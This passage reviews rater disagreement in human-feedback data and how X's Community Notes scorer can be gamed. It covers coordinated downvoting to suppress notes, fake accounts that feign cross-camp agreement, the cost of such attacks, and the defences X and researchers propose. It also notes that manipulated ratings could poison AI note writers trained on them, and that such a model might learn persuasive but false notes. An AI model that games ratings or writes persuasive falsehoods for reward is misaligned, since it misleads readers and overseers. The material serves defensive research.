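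Many models do not account for sincere disagreement between raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the standard preference model assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences, and that ignoring differences between raters can bias the scores. A common extension gives each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the shared scores. Under this extension, a rater who consistently has different preferences looks like a careless one.

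Some raters differ only in how they use the scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a reward model's predictions to each of 1,394 raters' habits, such as giving high marks or avoiding extremes. This reduced errors in predicting their scores by 8.6% without changing the model's ranking of the responses. Judging raters by their distance from the average score would have penalized some of them for these habits.

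*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) gives more direct evidence that dissent is often sincere. The paper studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labeled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, all three raters considered the post harmful and disagreed only on whether it was hateful or offensive.

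The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On those borderline posts, the highlighted words overlapped about as much between raters who chose different labels as between raters who agreed (an average of 0.59 compared with 0.57). Careless readers would probably have picked different words, so these raters seem to have read the same evidence and set different thresholds for hate. But three raters per post are too few to confirm this, and paid raters could also highlight plausible words.

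A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a majority of two is a noisy target. More worryingly, the model's average confidence was 71% when it was wrong about a borderline post. Modeling raters separately and averaging the predictions reduced this to 50% but did not improve accuracy on disputed posts. Keeping minority judgments therefore helped show where people disagree, but it did not settle which answer to give.

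Some raters who disagree with the others have no considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. Filtering out raters who disagree makes sense if they are meant to apply the developer's standards, but it defeats the purpose if they are meant to show what different people want. Coyne contrasts Anthropic's early project, which did not filter workers by agreement, with a 2022 OpenAI project that did.

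### Checks that don't rely on agreement

Comparing raters' answers with trusted ones can distinguish dissenters from attackers, but only on the questions checked. If the disputed custom accounts for 1% of comparisons, a random sample of 50 will probably miss it. The checks also favor the views of whoever writes the trusted answers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A developer would need roughly 155 checks per rater to tell a worker with that agreement rate from someone answering at random, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. Even then, a sincere rater with different values could fail. Questions with clear factual answers avoid that problem, but a bribed rater can answer them correctly and lie elsewhere.

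Identity checks are fairer to dissenters because they don't depend on anyone's opinions. A good identity check would expose the attack if the 100 votes for A came from one person with 100 accounts, but would not flag them if they came from a real community. It also wouldn't detect 100 real people who had each taken a bribe.

Assigning overlapping items to raters at random makes it hard for a group to gather on particular items, and it also reveals raters who agree suspiciously often. Raters with similar values should still disagree on some very close comparisons, while accounts that copy from one list of answers will not. But manipulated raters can add a few random answers to hide the pattern, and raters who share a background may have correlated views. It is therefore better to investigate suspicious agreement than to delete votes automatically.

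Random assignment is the safest default of these measures because it limits a group's power without requiring the developer to judge whether the group is sincere. But it cannot protect a sincere minority from being outvoted. Community Notes partly addresses this by looking for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

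## Community Notes, a public rating system under manipulation

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly under a post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Outside researchers can therefore test how few dishonest raters it would take to change the results, which they can't do with the ratings behind commercial AI models.

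### How the score rewards agreement across camps

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system, which Meta also uses. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating as

μ + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

Here μ is the overall level of ratings, the rater term measures how generous that rater usually is, and the note term is the note's score. The viewpoint factors can be positive or negative, and their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. X estimates all these numbers together from past ratings. It doesn't ask anyone about their politics, but the viewpoint factors usually track political orientation. A note appears only if its score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it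 passes several further checks.

If only one camp likes a note, the ratings fit two explanations: the note may be good, or it may just suit that camp. The fitting procedure penalizes large values, and it penalizes a note's score five times as heavily as its viewpoint factor, so it attributes much of the one-sided support to the viewpoint factor.

The table shows the effect for two camps of raters, with viewpoint factors of +0.5 and −0.5. It assumes that μ is 0.17 and that every rater term is zero, and it uses the penalties from *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

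| Ratings | Note's score | Note's viewpoint factor | Passes both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 helpful, all from one camp | 0.37 | 0.92 | No |
| 100 helpful from one camp, 10 not helpful from the other | 0.33 | 0.95 | No |
| 5 helpful from each camp | 0.44 | 0 | Yes |

A majority vote would approve all three notes. Even a million more votes from the same camp would not raise the first note's score above 0.37. The third note's ten ratings are each 0.83 above the overall level, and the penalty acts like about nine extra ratings of zero, so its score is 8.3 / 19, or 0.44.

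Because of those nine imaginary ratings, whether a note reaches the threshold also depends on how many ratings it has. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other main check but not the score threshold. A third of them had good enough ratings on average and only needed more ratings to pass.

The score also lacks a basic property of majority voting, where an extra vote for an option never hurts it. A lukewarm "helpful" rating can push a note below the threshold, and Selvam and colleagues show that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can raise the score.

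Requiring agreement between camps stops one from outvoting the other, but it also gives each camp nearly a veto. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue that the system therefore moderates polarizing content too little, which creates risks during elections. The requirement also does not protect every minority. In the earlier example about a religious custom, the 100 dissenters voted like everyone else on other topics, so the model would not place them in a separate camp.

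### Suppressing helpful notes

Blocking a note is easier than getting one shown. In the table's third case, two "not helpful" ratings, one from each camp, would lower the score from 0.44 to 0.38.

People have tried to manipulate ratings on the real system. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had already reached helpful status, and lost it after about a day. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since notes can also lose status as ordinary ratings come in.

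In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings to measure the effect of dishonest raters. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and assigned each note and rater a true viewpoint and each note a true level of helpfulness. They then generated about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters as unevenly as on X, and ran X's public code on them. Because they knew which notes were truly helpful, they could count how many of those the algorithm failed to publish.

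In the main test, coordinated raters marked down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated all other notes honestly. This manipulation began to harm the targeted notes when these raters made up about 5% of the pool. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, while notes leaning the other way were almost unaffected.

The share of raters needed to suppress notes was lower when the honest raters were polarized, or when raters mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other. Depending on the combination, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

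X's algorithm has a filter that removes raters who match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. It worked against small numbers of dishonest raters. But when dishonest raters marked down helpful notes of every kind, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of the pool, because their ratings had begun to determine the decisions they were checked against. Methods that estimate raters' reliability from agreement have the same weakness.

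The simulation overstates dishonest raters' power by letting them respond to each note's true helpfulness, which real people can only guess. But it also assigns ratings to notes at random, which understates their power because contributors on X choose what to rate and can gather on a single note. In the baseline case, with no dishonest raters, the algorithm still left roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished.

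The 5% to 20% range applies to a campaign against half of all notes. X's data included about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. Suppressing a single note takes far fewer. Laprevotte added ratings to real notes in a reconstruction of X's core scorer and found that five established accounts could suppress 66% of the published notes tested. The same number could promote only 4% of the notes still waiting for a decision. The reconstruction reproduces X's decisions only moderately well and omits some safeguards, so the contrast between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone.

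### Feigned agreement

Viewpoint factors come from rating histories, so one operator can control accounts that appear to belong to opposing camps. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, simulated this with 100 accounts that each submitted 100 ratings. They aimed to spread the accounts' viewpoint factors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, which covers most of the range among real users. The resulting factors ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

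They then calculated how many ratings from such accounts would lift recent notes over the threshold. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten ratings were enough for 7.0%, or 10.7% if the accounts could also reach more extreme viewpoints. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 27.2% and 31.6%. No note that X would have classed as not helpful could be lifted with fewer than ten ratings. They estimated that promoting one note with ten accounts would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone plans, because each account needs a verified number.

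These figures apply only to the core scorer. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks work better against accounts that an operator reuses on many notes. A third safeguard requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but accounts that fake agreement can easily meet it. Notes also attract more ratings once they appear, so a bad note may soon stop being shown.

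X added another check as a result of this research. The system asks randomly chosen contributors to rate some notes, and it now recalculates each score using only the ratings it solicited. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. An operator can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of them, the operator would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost per note from $30 to about $3,000. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, however, the check can only block notes, so it can't restore a good note that dishonest raters have pushed below the threshold.

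Another proposal changes the scoring model itself. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) presents a model that estimates how well each rater's ratings track note quality and weights them accordingly. The model matched the standard model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

### Publishing sooner

Notes on X have appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of its eventual viewers have already seen it. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 in response to criticism of such delays. Laprevotte reports that this second model, the Gaussian scorer, went live on November 10 and can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core scorer has evaluated them.

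Laprevotte proposes going further by publishing notes according to precedent. For each of the two camps, the rule records four quantities: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the center. It publishes a note if all of these conditions hold:

- The note does at least as well on all eight quantities as each of five notes that X published earlier.
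- No note that X rated not helpful does at least as well as this one on all eight.
- The total support exceeds a fixed minimum.
- The note would still pass after one more opposing rating of the greatest possible strength.

Unlike X's score, the rule never withdraws approval because of an extra supporting rating, as long as the estimates about raters stay fixed.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule approved 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 that X had not. It approved the notes they had in common a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Among ratings from randomly chosen raters, 85.8% were "helpful" for the additional notes, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all notes X published.

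Laprevotte suggests using the rule alongside X's current system and showing a note if either approves it. An attacker must then manipulate both to suppress a note, but only the weaker one to promote it. The table shows this for five established accounts. A safety margin requires a note to pass even without its one or two strongest supporting ratings.

| System | Published notes suppressed | Waiting notes promoted | Notes added | Median time compared with X |
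|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core scorer alone | 66.4% | 4.0% | – | – |
| With precedent rule | 52.5% | 17.7% | 35,945 | 0.9 hours earlier |
| With rule and margin of one rating | 55.9% | 11.9% | 19,927 | 0.2 hours earlier |
| With rule and margin of two ratings | 58.8% | 7.0% | 10,141 | 0.4 hours later |

The rule protects best against suppression when only one account is dishonest. That account could suppress 24.4% of published notes under the core scorer but 5.6% with the rule. The margins make promotion harder again, but a margin of two eliminates the entire gain in speed.

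### Training AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed also using human ratings to train the language models that write notes, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft. The developer would calculate the note's expected score from these predictions and use it as the reward. The language model would learn to write notes that both camps like, rather than ones that please the average rater.

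The proposal also lists several risks. A model might learn to write persuasive but false notes, settle on a bland style that offends nobody, or produce more notes than people can rate.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Writer, an AI system that X's team now trains on community ratings. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, the company's language model, one of which has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. A third version, also trained on Community Notes data, rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. In June 2026, Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings.

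Manipulated ratings could therefore affect much more than the notes they rate. A note that succeeded because raters feigned agreement could enter the training data as an example of what both camps like. Nobody has yet measured how many such notes it would take to change the writer trained on that data.

Ratings also affect what an AI writer can publish while it operates. X lets an AI writer with a 10% success rate submit 50 notes a day and one with a 20% success rate submit 500, so raters who lowered a writer's success rate from 20% to 10% could cut its daily limit by 90%. Community Writer withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three, although a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear. This saves volunteers' time but gives the first few raters unusual power.

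Raters can also influence AI drafts without any model training. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note and people rate it and suggest changes. Scoring begins after five ratings, and the system replaces unpopular versions more readily than successful ones.

### Lessons for paid rating

X accepts any volunteer who has been active for six months, has a verified phone number and has a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). A company that hires raters can avoid some of X's problems because it can check identities more thoroughly and doesn't have to let strangers join. But ten captured raters, a negligible share of X's pool, would be more than 4% of the 227 raters who worked on MultiPref.

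The vendor can also assign all the work at random, which makes it hard for a group of manipulated raters to concentrate on particular items. X can use the ratings it solicits only to check those that people volunteer.

Because X publishes its code and ratings, an outsider can estimate every account's viewpoint factor and rehearse an attack, which is much harder with a vendor's private data. But publication also let Selvam and colleagues find the weakness and helped X fix part of it. A vendor with private data would need to commission similar tests.

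Scoring by agreement across camps is hard to copy directly because it needs many ratings per item and a long history for each rater. X's data averaged about 70 ratings per note in June 2025, while MultiPref has four per pair. With the worked example's settings, four "helpful" ratings split evenly between the camps would give a score of only 0.26. A developer could instead train a reward model to predict each camp's ratings, as Li and colleagues suggest, but fake accounts that had pretended to belong to a camp would distort those predictions too.
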